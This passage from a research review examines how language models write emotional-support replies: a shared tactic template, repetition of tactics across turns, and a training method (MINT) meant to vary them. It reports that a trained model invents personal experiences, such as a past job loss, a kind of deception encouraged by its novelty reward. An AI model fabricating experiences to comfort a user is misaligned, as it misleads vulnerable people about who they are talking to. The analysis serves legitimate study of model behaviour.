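Otherwise, the freelancers used mostly the same tactics as the models. They paraphrased in 91.0% of replies and gave advice in 88.6%. Their replies contained 5.5 different tactics on average, compared with 5.1 to 5.5 for the models, and the order of tactics from most to least common was nearly identical for both groups (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). If the models were more formulaic than these writers, most of the difference must have been in how they put the tactics together.

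### Coding a reply

Gueorguieva and colleagues described the template with a regular expression, a notation that programmers use to search text for patterns. They turned each reply into a string of letters, one per tactic, and counted several pieces of advice in a row as a single A. The full template is:

`^X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+`

The `^` marks the start of the reply. Square brackets mean "any one of these letters", `?` means "once or not at all", and `+` means "one or more times". A reply may open with an emotional expression, must then paraphrase or validate, and may add one more emotional expression or some empowerment. After that, blocks of advice, information and paraphrasing alternate with blocks of validation, emotional expression, empowerment and reappraisal.

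Here is an invented reply to the person who failed the accounting exam, with each phrase coded:

| Phrase | Letter | Part of the template |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry to hear this." | X | `X?` |
| "It makes sense that" | V | `[PV]+` |
| "you can't sleep after failing again." | P | `[PV]+` |
| "You've shown real determination." | E | `[XE]?` |
| "You could ask your tutor for feedback," | A | `[AIP]+` |
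| "because tutors can often see where the marks went." | I | `[AIP]+` |
| "One exam doesn't define you." | R | `[VXER]+` |
| "Try to get some rest tonight." | A | `[AIP]+` |

The reply becomes XVPEAIRA. In the reading shown in the table, it stops before the last two blocks of the template but still counts as a match, because a short reply needs only to complete the opening, which runs from the start to the first `[AIP]+`, and then end where a block ends.

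Two percentages describe how well the template fits. Coverage across replies is the share of all replies that match. Coverage within a reply is the share of its tactics that the template accounts for, averaged over the matching replies only. In the invented reply, the opening alone accounts for six of the eight tactics, or 75%, and the full template accounts for all of them. A long pattern usually matches fewer replies but covers more of each one, so the researchers searched for patterns that scored well on both measures.

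| Writer | Replies that match the opening (%) | Replies that match the full template (%) | Coverage within those replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: freelancers | 61.0 | 40.3 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.1 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 91.1 | 90.1 | 92.1 |
| Study 2: Reddit commenters | 11.7 | 6.4 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 71.9 | 68.9 | 87.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.9 | 82.9 | 91.3 |
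| Qwen3 | 61.9 | 59.9 | 81.1 |

The 90.3% figure for Reddit commenters applies only to the 6.4% of comments that matched.

### How strict is the template?

Most of the template is permissive, although it looks like a long fixed sequence. Each of its seven tactics belongs to either `[AIP]` or `[VXER]`, so any string of those tactics, in any order, splits into alternating blocks from the two groups. Once a reply has matched the opening, it can fail the full template only by using one of the three missing tactics (self-disclosure, questioning or assistance) before the template is complete. If the invented reply had included the question "Who have you told?" just before "One exam doesn't define you", it would no longer match.

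The results fit this interpretation. Qwen2.5 hardly ever used the three missing tactics, and its match rate fell by only one percentage point between the opening and the full template. Llama 3.1 used them more, and its match rate fell by seven points. The freelancers' match rate fell by almost 21 points.

The template's opening is also fairly loose. The single sentence "It's understandable that you feel overwhelmed" satisfies the whole opening, because the sentence counts as validation followed by paraphrasing, and paraphrasing can also fill the `[AIP]+` block.

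The finding holds, but it is narrower than the word "template" suggests. These models nearly always begin by acknowledging the seeker's situation or feelings, then continue without talking about themselves, asking anything or offering help. After the opening, the match rates are evidence of what the models leave out, but only weak evidence that they follow a set order.

### Are people really more varied?

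Gueorguieva and colleagues conclude that human replies are more diverse, but they searched the Study 1 replies for a template that would describe what models write, then checked how often people's replies fit it. They didn't run a similar search for the pattern that best fits people. Self-disclosure appeared in 68.2% of the Reddit comments, so a template such as "that happened to me, and here's what I did" might have matched many of them and no model replies.

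The check on new data is more convincing for the models. The researchers fixed the template before Study 2, and it still matched 60–83% of replies from newer models to different posts, so it was not specific to the first 303 replies.

The people and the models also had different instructions. The models had to act as a peer supporter and write an empathic reply of 100 to 150 words. The freelancers had to write as a close friend, at any length, and their instructions suggested starting by identifying what the person was feeling. That suggestion could have led them to use the template's opening. The Reddit commenters had no instructions.

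The word limit probably matters less than it seems to, because some models did not follow it. GPT-4 Turbo's replies averaged 234 words, the same as the freelancers', but still matched the template about twice as often.

The bigger difficulty is that the measured difference between models and people depends heavily on which people are chosen. The human match rate was 40.3% for the freelancers but only 6.4% for the Reddit commenters. How often the two groups used each tactic correlated only weakly (0.37), while older and newer models in each family correlated at 0.85 or more. Trained counsellors might fit the template better than either group, because their professional norms discourage self-disclosure. Some of the freelancers may also have used AI, which would have inflated their match rate, and the study did little to prevent this.

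The human figure in Study 1 pools the writing of 27 people, while each model figure comes from one model. A single person might comfort everybody in much the same way, and the pooled data wouldn't show it.

### People rate these replies highly

In Study 1, 500 online participants rated the replies for empathy on a five-point scale without knowing who had written them. The freelancers' replies averaged 3.71, and the three models' replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. Lee and colleagues had already found the same preference with GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Mistral, although a single research assistant wrote all the human replies in that study. In one review that Gueorguieva and colleagues cite, all 19 comparisons favoured AI. However, people rate a reply lower when they're told an AI wrote it.

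Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that models score well because they have learned a template people like. This is plausible, but they compare ratings by writer and don't report whether replies that fit the template scored higher than replies that didn't. The freelancers' replies would allow a good test, since about 40% of them matched the template. Each participant also rated only four to eight replies, which is probably too few for a repeated structure to become tiresome. These ratings also can't show whether the uniformity harms people.

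*Empathy on Demand* (Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand, 2026), a study of verbal harassment, shows more clearly how little model replies vary in quality. It collected 3,652 replies to people who had received one of six abusive comments online, from "You are an idiot" to "You deserve to die". Members of the public wrote 604 of the replies, 216 mental health professionals wrote 648, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Pixtral 12B wrote the other 2,400. GPT-4o then scored every reply from 1 to 7 on three qualities. The table gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

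| Quality | Models | Professionals | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the person's perspective | 5.86 (0.38) | 2.64 (1.56) | 2.33 (1.42) |
| Validating their emotions | 5.92 (0.35) | 2.44 (1.47) | 2.60 (1.49) |
| Encouraging action | 6.82 (0.45) | 2.74 (1.69) | 3.37 (1.80) |

The human scores were roughly four times as spread out as the model scores, partly because 820 people wrote the human replies and only four models wrote the others, so differences between individuals widened the human spread. The model replies also averaged 6.82 on a scale that stops at 7, which left little room for variation. GPT-4o scored its own replies along with the others, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that LLM judges prefer their own writing.

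Bergner and colleagues also had 431 people imagine receiving one of the comments and rate three replies to it, one each from GPT-4o, a professional and a member of the public. GPT-4o's replies averaged 4.95 on perspective-taking, compared with 4.23 for the professionals and 4.11 for the public. People agreed with GPT-4o about which replies were better, but saw a much smaller gap. The standard deviations were also much closer, at 1.25 for GPT-4o and 1.45 for each human group. These deviations don't reliably measure how varied the replies were, because they include disagreement among raters and because the researchers had picked replies typical of each group.

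The models were consistent in how empathic they sounded, but replies with similar scores can differ in content. The models suggested 5.6 ways of coping per reply, compared with 1.3 for human supporters, and drew on a broader range.

### The same habits in models from 2026

Notsu, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures*, tested more recent models and gave them no instructions. In June 2026 they sent 54 messages about everyday troubles to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two clinically trained coders sorted the parts of the 162 replies by function, without knowing which model had written them:

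| Function | Share of replies (%) |
|---|---|
| Acknowledging and validating | 89.5 |
| Suggestions aimed at the emotion, such as reframing a thought | 84.6 |
| Explaining or interpreting the emotion | 67.3 |
| Practical suggestions | 49.4 |
| Questions and invitations to reflect | 35.2 |
| Naming an emotion the user hadn't mentioned | 32.1 |

The combination of validation and suggestions therefore appears even when nobody asks the model for empathy. The models differ more in how often they ask questions. Opus 4.7 invited the user to explore their experience in about two-thirds of its replies, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in fewer than a tenth and more often told the user what they were feeling. In Study 1 of the template research, no model asked questions in more than 10.9% of its replies, so at least one newer model no longer follows that part of the pattern.

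Notsu and colleagues had no human replies for comparison and did not analyse the order of the functions, so their results can't show whether the newer models fit the template. The same three models also wrote the 54 messages, and people may describe their troubles less tidily. The two coders settled their categories through discussion and did not calculate how far they agreed.

*HEART* compares models with people on their use of 15 support strategies. The models relied mainly on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. The standard deviation of the strategy rates, which is higher when a supporter uses a few strategies much more than the rest, was 16.3 for people and between 20.8 and 22.9 for the model families. It was higher for every model family than for people, but the gap is smaller than one might expect from the template figures.

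All of this evidence is about the structure of single replies. It doesn't measure tactic stickiness, the probability that a tactic in one supporter turn appears again in the next.

### Do all models write alike?

The template matched replies from three developers' models, so models may resemble one another in general. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor about time. They reported detailed results for 25 of the models, with 50 responses per model to each request.

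The similarity scores come from embeddings, which turn a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A score near 1 means two texts are very close. Responses from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

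As a baseline for these scores, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. That baseline is very low for comparing answers to the same request, which will resemble each other even if their ideas differ.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore measured the similarity between responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was already 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Some excess similarity remains, but it is much smaller than the original comparison implied. Neither study compared the models with people, who might well describe time as a river too.

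This work is only indirect evidence about comforting replies, because the requests were general and embeddings capture subject and wording better than the function of each phrase. A reply about an exam and one about a divorce can share a template and still get a low similarity score. Homogeneity in creative writing makes a shared habit in emotional support more believable, but emotional support needs to be tested separately.

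### Where a shared template could come from

The obvious first explanation is that models learned the template from human writing in pretraining. The freelancers show that some people comfort others in this way, and their favourite tactics closely match the models'. This match supports the explanation with evidence from emotional support itself. But human writing can't explain why models would use the pattern so much more regularly than the people they learned it from.

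Preference training could supply the missing step. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters systematically prefer familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They identify it as a major cause of mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving the same few answers when it could give many. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), which reviews this work, raters favour responses to which an untuned model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

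A short calculation shows how a mild preference of this kind could have a large effect. Suppose the reward for a reply $y$ is its real quality $q(y)$ plus a bonus for familiarity:

$$r(y) = q(y) + \alpha \log P_0(y)$$

Here $P_0(y)$ is the probability that the model gave the reply before preference training, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' taste for the familiar. If $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, the probabilities that best balance the reward against that penalty are

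$$\pi(y) \propto P_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,q(y)/\beta}$$

If two replies are equally good, only the first factor separates them. Suppose the model initially opens with "I'm so sorry you're going through this" 60% of the time and with something less usual 40% of the time. If $\alpha$ is four times $\beta$, the exponent is 5, and the standard opening's share rises to 88%, even though the raters found the unusual opening only a little less familiar and did not judge it to be worse.

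The bias was discovered outside emotional support. Responses to factual questions can be matched on correctness, but a comforting message has no correct answer to match on. It is well established that raters like model replies, but it is still only an inference that they like them for being typical, or that this preference produced the template.

Fine-tuning on example conversations may also contribute. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites research that traces much of the lost variety to this earlier stage. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that fine-tuning can leave a model less or more varied than its target data, depending on the model and the dataset. A developer's choice of examples could therefore matter a great deal.

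Between the two studies, the template's match rate fell from 90.1% to 59.9% for Qwen, but only from 85.1% to 82.9% for Llama. For both families, the second study used different posts and replaced human labels with Claude's, so those changes alone can't easily explain Qwen's drop. Something about the newer Qwen model probably does, although the study can't show what.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data sources and training on text from other models make rival companies' models resemble each other, but they tested neither explanation. The prompt may be a simpler explanation for the similar replies in the template research, where every model was asked for an empathetic reply of at most 150 words. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a request for a metaphor made the responses measurably more varied, though it didn't clearly increase the number of distinct ideas. Gueorguieva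 and colleagues did not vary their prompt in this way, or test models that remember a user from earlier conversations.

None of these studies compared one model's replies across the stages of its training, which would test the training explanation directly. Researchers could give the model the same messages from people in distress at each stage and code the tactics in its replies. If the template is weak after pretraining and strong after preference training, the raters' preferences may well be the cause.

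## How the same moves recur through a conversation

A shared template matters more if the model repeats the same moves when the seeker writes again, perhaps to explain why the first advice won't work. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) measured how often models do this and trained two small models to do it less. Some of the team also worked on the template research, which used the same ten empathic tactics.

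### Tactic stickiness

Their measure is tactic stickiness, the chance that a tactic carries over from one supporter turn to the next:

$$\text{stickiness}(T) = P(T \in \text{turn}_t \mid T \in \text{turn}_{t-1})$$

Suppose a model replies to the person who failed the accounting exam by restating the problem, saying that anyone would be upset, and suggesting a talk with their tutor. The person answers that they're too ashamed to face the tutor. The model says that many people feel that way and suggests an email. The person then says the real problem is that they feel stupid, not the tutor. The model says that feeling is normal and asks what makes them think they're stupid.

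| Reply | Tactics | Tactics repeated from the reply before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paraphrasing, validation, advice | – |
| 2 | Validation, advice | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | Validation, questioning | 1 of 2 |

The model had five chances to repeat a tactic and took three of them, so its stickiness in this conversation is 0.60.

To label thousands of real replies, Zhan and colleagues trained a tagger from Llama 3.1 8B. It has ten small add-ons, each of which checks sentences for one tactic. The training sentences came from the template research, and models had written about 80% of them. On unseen human-written replies, the tagger's F1 score averaged 0.80, with a high of 0.94 for questions and a low of 0.59 for reappraisal.

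The model replies came from 322 emotional support conversations between chatbots and real users. Some came from WildChat, a large collection of ChatGPT logs, and the rest from *SENSE-7* (2025), a dataset in which people rated the empathy of general-purpose models they had talked to. The human replies came from 50 conversations in Lend-an-Ear, a separate benchmark. The table compares each supporter turn with the same supporter's previous turn.

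| Supporter | Pairs of turns | Overlap in word pairs | BERTScore | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 265 | 0.022 | 0.865 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,066 | 0.100 | 0.860 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 228 | 0.089 | 0.858 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 103 | 0.119 | 0.860 | 0.50 |

All three models date from 2023, and each repeated tactics at roughly twice the human rate. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context, is only slightly higher for people than for the models. Consecutive replies in a conversation usually concern the same problem, so they will score as similar in meaning whether a person or a model wrote them. Raw BERTScores for English text also tend to fall in a narrow range, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

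Zhan and colleagues say that standard similarity metrics miss the repetition. BERTScore did, but the overlap in word pairs was four to five times higher for the models than for people, a wider gap than in stickiness. Longer replies share more word pairs by chance, so length probably explains part of that gap. Still, a simple count of repeated phrases would have flagged these models.

### How much of the repetition is chance?

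Stickiness has a similar problem with length, because a reply that uses many tactics will repeat some of them by chance. If a supporter chooses tactics independently of the previous turn, uses all ten equally often and averages $m$ tactics per turn, any given tactic appears in $m/10$ of turns. This is also the probability that a tactic used in one turn appears again in the next.

People in the Lend-an-Ear conversations used 1.97 tactics per turn, which would give them a stickiness of about 0.20 by chance alone. They scored 0.27. Zhan and colleagues also had two untrained Qwen3 models from 2025 write replies for the same conversations. These models used 4.49 and 4.65 tactics per turn, so even with no tendency to repeat tactics, they would score about 0.45 and 0.47, more than twice the chance score for people.

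Favourite tactics raise the chance rate further. If a supporter uses tactic $i$ in a share $p_i$ of turns, and again ignores the previous turn, the expected stickiness over all the chances to repeat is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i}$$

A supporter who uses each of two tactics in 90% of turns and each of the other eight in 10% averages only 2.6 tactics per turn, but the formula gives a stickiness of 0.65. The models from 2023 also used some tactics much more than others. They gave advice in 64–89% of their turns and information in 63–80%, but asked questions in 25–34%, compared with 42% for people. A model that gives advice in 80% of its turns will follow advice with more advice 80% of the time, even if its tactics in one turn don't depend on those in the turn before.

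To account for this, Zhan and colleagues also calculated how often each tactic appears when the previous turn did *not* contain it. In the invented exam conversation, the second and third replies had 15 chances between them to introduce a tactic that was missing from the reply before, and only the question did so, a rate of 0.07. If a supporter chose tactics without regard to the previous turn, each tactic would be equally likely whether or not that turn contained it, however popular the tactic was. The two probabilities were fairly close for people but far apart for the models, and the tactics the models used most were also the ones they repeated most. Some repetition therefore remains after allowing for chance, although the study doesn't give a single figure for it.

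A gap of this kind still doesn't prove that a model repeats a move because it has just used it, since some conversations call for more advice than others. Suppose a model gives advice in 90% of its turns to people who keep asking what to do and in 30% of its turns to everyone else, regardless of what it did in the previous turn. If the two groups have equally many turns, the pooled data will show advice in 75% of the turns that follow advice, but in only 37.5% of the turns that don't. This would look like strong repetition, even though the model was only giving more advice to the people who asked for it.

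Each Qwen3 reply continued a conversation between people, so the stickiness score compares it with a human supporter's previous turn, and Qwen3 can't have been repeating itself. The untrained models still scored 0.51 and 0.57, about the same as the 2023 models that had written both turns. Qwen3 may have picked up some tactics from the human supporter, but the number of tactics in its replies accounts for most of its score. The smaller model scored 0.06 above the simple chance estimate and the larger one 0.10 above it, compared with 0.07 for people.

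The doubling is therefore a real difference in what seekers receive, but it is weaker evidence that models fail to adapt, because much of it probably comes from models putting more into every reply. Bergner and colleagues found a similar density of suggestions in single replies.

The two sets of conversations also differ in ways that no calculation can remove. The models were answering chatbot users about their own problems, while several Lend-an-Ear conversations open with an identical message from the seeker, which suggests prepared scenarios. The human supporters wrote about 21 words per turn, and some of their support was poor. One answered a person who had missed a promotion with three turns of only questions, including a one-word guess at nepotism, and had a stickiness of 1. Another scored 0 by using different tactics in each of three turns, ending with an appeal to turn to Jesus Christ.

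A low score therefore does not by itself indicate good support. The human therapists Baldo and colleagues studied reflected, validated or paraphrased in more than half of their turns, so they must sometimes have done so in consecutive turns. A fairer test would have models and people, including trained supporters, answer the same seekers.

### Rewarding a change of tactics

Zhan and colleagues tested whether training could reduce this repetition. They applied their method, Multi-turn Inter-tactic Novelty Training (MINT), to Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, both tiny by the standards of late 2026.

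The training material is the 322 chatbot conversations. At each supporter turn, the model reads the conversation so far and writes eight candidate replies. The tagger labels every sentence in each candidate, and a program counts how many sentences contain each tactic. It does the same for the previous supporter turn, then turns both sets of counts into shares that add up to 1. If $c_k$ is the number of sentences with tactic $k$, its share is

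$$\frac{c_k + 0.1}{\sum_j c_j + 10 \times 0.1}$$

The 0.1 is a smoothing constant. It gives every tactic a small share even when the reply doesn't use it, which prevents a division by zero in the next step.

That step compares the two sets of shares by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. With $b(k)$ for the shares before and $a(k)$ for the shares after,

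$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{10} a(k)\,\ln\frac{a(k)}{b(k)}$$

The program caps $D$ at 5, so that an extreme change can't earn an enormous reward.

Suppose the previous turn had three sentences of advice and one of validation, and the new reply consists of two questions. Smoothing raises the previous turn's total from 4 to 5, and advice has a share of 3.1/5, or 0.62. It raises the new reply's total from 2 to 3, and questioning has a share of 2.1/3, or 0.70.

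| Tactic | Share before | Share after | Contribution to $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning | 0.02 | 0.70 | 2.49 |
| Advice | 0.62 | 0.033 | −0.10 |
| Validation | 0.22 | 0.033 | −0.06 |
| The other seven together | 0.14 | 0.233 | 0.12 |

The contributions add up to about 2.45. If the new reply had instead contained two more sentences of advice, $D$ would be about 0.16. With one sentence of advice and one question, it would be about 0.93. Almost all the reward comes from the tactic that was missing before. Dropping an old tactic helps only because it leaves a larger share for the new one.

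Novelty alone would be a poor goal, since a model could earn it by answering grief with a random fact. MINT therefore adds a quality reward from PsychoCounsel, a model that scores counselling replies. Its developers trained it on more than 36,000 pairs of replies, using preferences based on seven principles from professional counselling. The program rescales both rewards within each group of eight candidates, so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1. The total is

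$$r = \ell\,(q + d)$$

where $q$ is the rescaled quality and $d$ the rescaled divergence. The factor $\ell$ is 1 for replies of up to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and shrinks for longer ones, so a reply of 400 tokens keeps half its reward. The program also penalises any reply that prints the names of the tactics. The model then learns from these rewards through GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier.

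This design adds the quality and novelty rewards instead of multiplying them, so it can credit variety even when the reply is unsupportive, although Zhan and colleagues say it does not. A candidate with a quality of 0.5 and the highest novelty gets 1.5, which beats a candidate with the highest quality and a novelty of 0.4. The novelty reward also depends only on the current and previous turns, so a model that alternated between advice and validation for a whole conversation would get a high novelty reward every time and have a stickiness of zero.

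### What the training changed

Each model wrote replies for all 315 supporter turns in the Lend-an-Ear conversations. An LLM judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored every reply from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Validating emotions, encouraging the seeker to say more and showing understanding count in a reply's favor, while unsolicited advice, talking about oneself and dismissing emotions count against it. The empathy score is the average of all six, with the scores for the three negative qualities reversed. The judge agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

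| Method | 1.7B: tactics per turn | 1.7B: stickiness | 1.7B: empathy | 4B: tactics per turn | 4B: stickiness | 4B: empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be empathic, no training | 4.49 | 0.51 | 3.60 | 4.65 | 0.57 | 3.75 |
| Prompt listing the tactics already used | 3.63 | 0.40 | 3.89 | 4.54 | 0.40 | 3.78 |
| Training on quality alone | 6.43 | 0.65 | 4.42 | 6.58 | 0.67 | 4.62 |
| Quality and novelty (MINT) | 5.04 | 0.51 | 4.54 | 4.67 | 0.42 | 4.67 |
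| Quality and breadth within a turn | 8.57 | 0.86 | 3.56 | 8.83 | 0.86 | 3.49 |
| Quality, novelty and breadth | 6.77 | 0.64 | 4.25 | 7.73 | 0.72 | 4.08 |

The human supporters' own replies scored 2.90 for empathy on the same scale.

The 4B model gives the clearest result. Its stickiness fell 26.3%, from 0.57 to 0.42, which is slightly below the simple chance estimate of 0.47. The number of tactics per turn stayed almost the same, so shorter lists of tactics can't explain the drop. The model must have learned to favour tactics not used in the previous turn.

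The 1.7B model's stickiness stayed at 0.51. After training, the model used about half a tactic more per turn, which would normally raise the score slightly, so MINT may have reduced repetition enough to offset that rise. But a seeker would have met as many repeated tactics as before.

Rated empathy rose for both models, by 25.3% on average. Zhan (2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, reports 24.5% for the 4B model alone. Most of the gain came from the quality reward, since training on quality alone raised empathy to 4.42 and 4.62. More than half of MINT's improvement came from one item, encouraging the seeker to say more, on which the 4B model rose from 1.64 to 4.86. Unsolicited advice fell from 2.01 to 1.11. Both changes counter the 2023 models' habit of giving a lot of advice, and they may matter more to a seeker than the change in stickiness.

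Training on quality alone made repetition worse, raising stickiness from 0.51 to 0.65 for the smaller model and from 0.57 to 0.67 for the larger one. The replies also grew from about 70 words to about 200 and used roughly two more tactics each. With that many tactics per reply, stickiness would be expected to reach 0.64 and 0.66 by chance alone. The training seems to have taught the models to fit many tactics into each reply, which leaves few new ones for the next.

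The empathy score encourages the same habit. It rewards validation, paraphrasing and questions in every turn, so a model that did all three each time would score well. A supporter who listened in one turn and helped with a plan in the next would lose points in both turns.

Zhan and colleagues also tried rewarding breadth within a reply, measured by the entropy of its tactics. The models then used more than eight of the ten tactics in each turn, and empathy fell below that of the untrained models. Self-disclosure is one of the ten, and the 4B model's score for talking about itself rose from 1.08 to 4.23. Zhu and colleagues saw a modest benefit from letting a model combine strategies, but allowing combinations is a much weaker incentive than rewarding a model for using as many tactics as possible.

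Training the models on quality with a bonus for less predictable word choice did not help much either. Stickiness was 0.63 for the smaller model and 0.57 for the larger, no lower than without training. A model can phrase its advice in many ways and still give advice in every turn.

Zhan and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no retraining. They listed the tactics from each earlier supporter turn in the prompt and told the model to prefer ones it had not used. Stickiness fell to 0.40 for both models, lower than MINT achieved for either, so the study's claim that MINT beats every alternative on both measures is wrong for stickiness. MINT still has the better combination of scores, because the prompted models scored much lower on empathy. For a developer who can't retrain a model, the prompt is a reasonable start. It also takes the whole conversation into account, while MINT's reward uses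 only the previous turn.

### Replies that still sound alike

The project page for *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* publishes tagged replies to three conversations, which show how much the MINT model can still repeat itself after training. In one conversation, a person describes feeling detached from everything, and all three of the model's replies begin with "Your words feel heavy". Elsewhere, it repeats phrases such as "You're not alone in this" and "You've got this", and keeps asking about one small step.

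The published tags show the same thing. Across the three conversations, the MINT model's replies repeat 38 of the 47 tactics available to repeat, or 81%. The untrained model repeats 18 of 24, or 75%. Three conversations are far too few to overturn the results from 315 turns, and the MINT replies in them use unusually many tactics. But they suggest that a model could keep repeating its own tactics and still score well on the main test, because that test compares each reply with the human supporter's previous turn.

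The transcripts also contain invented experiences. After a person describes losing their job, the MINT model claims to have faced a similar loss "a few years back". The practitioners in the study by Iftikhar and colleagues would call this deceptive. A reward for unused tactics encourages it, because self-disclosure is usually one of them. On average the MINT models rarely talked about themselves (1.06 and 1.15 out of 5), so the quality reward seems to have limited this in most replies. However, the tagger can miss self-disclosure, as when it labelled "I've been there too, struggling with feeling unseen in my own career" as paraphrasing.

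It also treated questions inconsistently, counting a human supporter's "Do you wanna talk about what happened?" as questioning but not the untrained model's "Would you like to talk more about what's been on your mind?" If errors like this are common, the models ask more questions than it counted.

### Whether users mind

The evidence that repetition bothers people comes from 69 of the *SENSE-7* conversations, which users rated afterwards. Users whose conversations had higher stickiness tended to be less willing to use the AI again (rank correlation −0.287, where −1 would mean a perfectly opposite order and 0 no relation). Stickiness also went with lower ratings for success, engagement and a positive interaction, but these correlations were weaker (−0.155 to −0.177) and could easily be chance.

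Zhan and colleagues overstate the result when they call it direct evidence that repetition has consequences. They ran eight such tests, four with stickiness and four with the number of new tactics, and only the one for willingness to return reached significance, with a p-value of 0.017. If the tests were independent and there were no real correlations, at least one of the eight would give a p-value that low about one time in eight. The correlation also doesn't establish causation. A model that writes long lists of advice will have high stickiness, and users may dislike the length or the advice. Someone with an intractable problem may also get the same suggestions repeatedly and leave dissatisfied for reasons that have little to do with the tactics.

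An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to a model with or without the training and asking whether they would come back. Zhan and colleagues did not run one and never tested the trained models in conversation with live users. The models also did not continue from their own earlier replies, because the seeker's next message had answered a human supporter and would no longer have made sense. The researchers avoided live tests because participants would have had to share distressing experiences with an experimental system. They thought this would first require safeguards such as access to human support and a way to stop at any point.

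## When standard comfort does not suit the person

Irritation at repetition is a fairly mild complaint about models that have only a few ways of comforting people. A more serious argument has three steps:

1. People in distress need different things from a supporter.
2. A model with a narrow set of replies ignores some of those differences.
3. Some people therefore get a reply that suits them badly.

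Whether a stock reply harms someone it doesn't suit depends on what they would have received instead. It may be worse than a good friend's reply but better than silence or an insult.

### Do models respond to what people need?

It is fairly clear that people's needs differ. *Moodie* (2026), a design study of chatbots for people with a fear of missing out, showed participants a comforting reply and a practical one. Participants saw uses for both. One preferred comfort when overwhelmed and practical suggestions when calmer, so the same person can need different replies at different times.

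Whether models ignore these differences is less clear. *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) covers 3,170 turns of simulated conversation. When the person seeking support seemed more distressed, the models taught and explained less, gave more emotional support and pointed to other sources of help more often. But they gave advice about as often at every level of distress, in 58.9% of turns overall.

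*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan et al., 2026) tested whether a model distinguishes people who are venting, and mostly want to be heard, from people asking for advice on what to do next. The researchers took 2,991 Reddit posts, about half of each kind, and left out any that used words such as "venting" or "advice", so the model had to infer the purpose. GPT-5.6 Luna answered each post three times: without instructions, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist.

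Two other models then scored the replies on nine behaviours, which fell into three groups. Soothing means validating feelings, calming the person or affirming their worth. Reframing means offering another interpretation, explaining some psychology or gently questioning a moral judgement. Endorsing means agreeing with the person about why something happened or who is to blame, or raising the emotional intensity. If the person who failed the accounting exam writes that the tutor marked them down out of spite, "That must feel awful" is soothing, "markers often have to follow a strict scheme" is reframing, and "she clearly has it in for you" is endorsing.

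The model's replies to venting were more soothing than its replies to requests for advice, by 0.58 standard deviations. They also endorsed the poster's account more, by 0.31, and this second gap was 0.23 after the researchers adjusted for the length, topic and negativity of the posts. In a larger collection of posts by people who had written both kinds, the venting posts used more all-or-nothing language. The model may therefore be giving extra agreement to accounts that are already one-sided.

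The two personas changed the replies in different ways. The table gives the change from replies written without instructions, in standard deviations.

| Persona | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Licensed therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

The therapist persona soothed more and agreed less, so a model can comfort people without taking their side. But agreement is sometimes appropriate, since a person whose employer has cheated them may need to hear that the employer was wrong.

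Most replies were written in a way that should calm people. Each of the three soothing behaviours appeared in at least 80% of them, while 18.6% raised the emotional intensity, with no reliable difference between the personas. The 18.6% figure may overstate the problem, because the scoring guide also counted replies that only kept attention on the distressing events. Chi and colleagues analysed only the first reply to each post and did not measure how people felt afterwards, so we can't tell from the study whether the replies calmed or upset them.

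It does show why a badly suited reply can go unnoticed. A group of 94 American adults rated the friend, therapist and uninstructed replies as almost equally helpful (2.87, 2.78 and 2.73 out of 4). When they looked for endorsement, their majority verdict caught only 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained annotators had both marked. Thirty instances is a small sample, the two annotators agreed only moderately about endorsement, and the raters were judging replies to somebody else. Still, high ratings for model empathy are weak evidence that the replies suit the people who receive them.

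### Misplaced positivity

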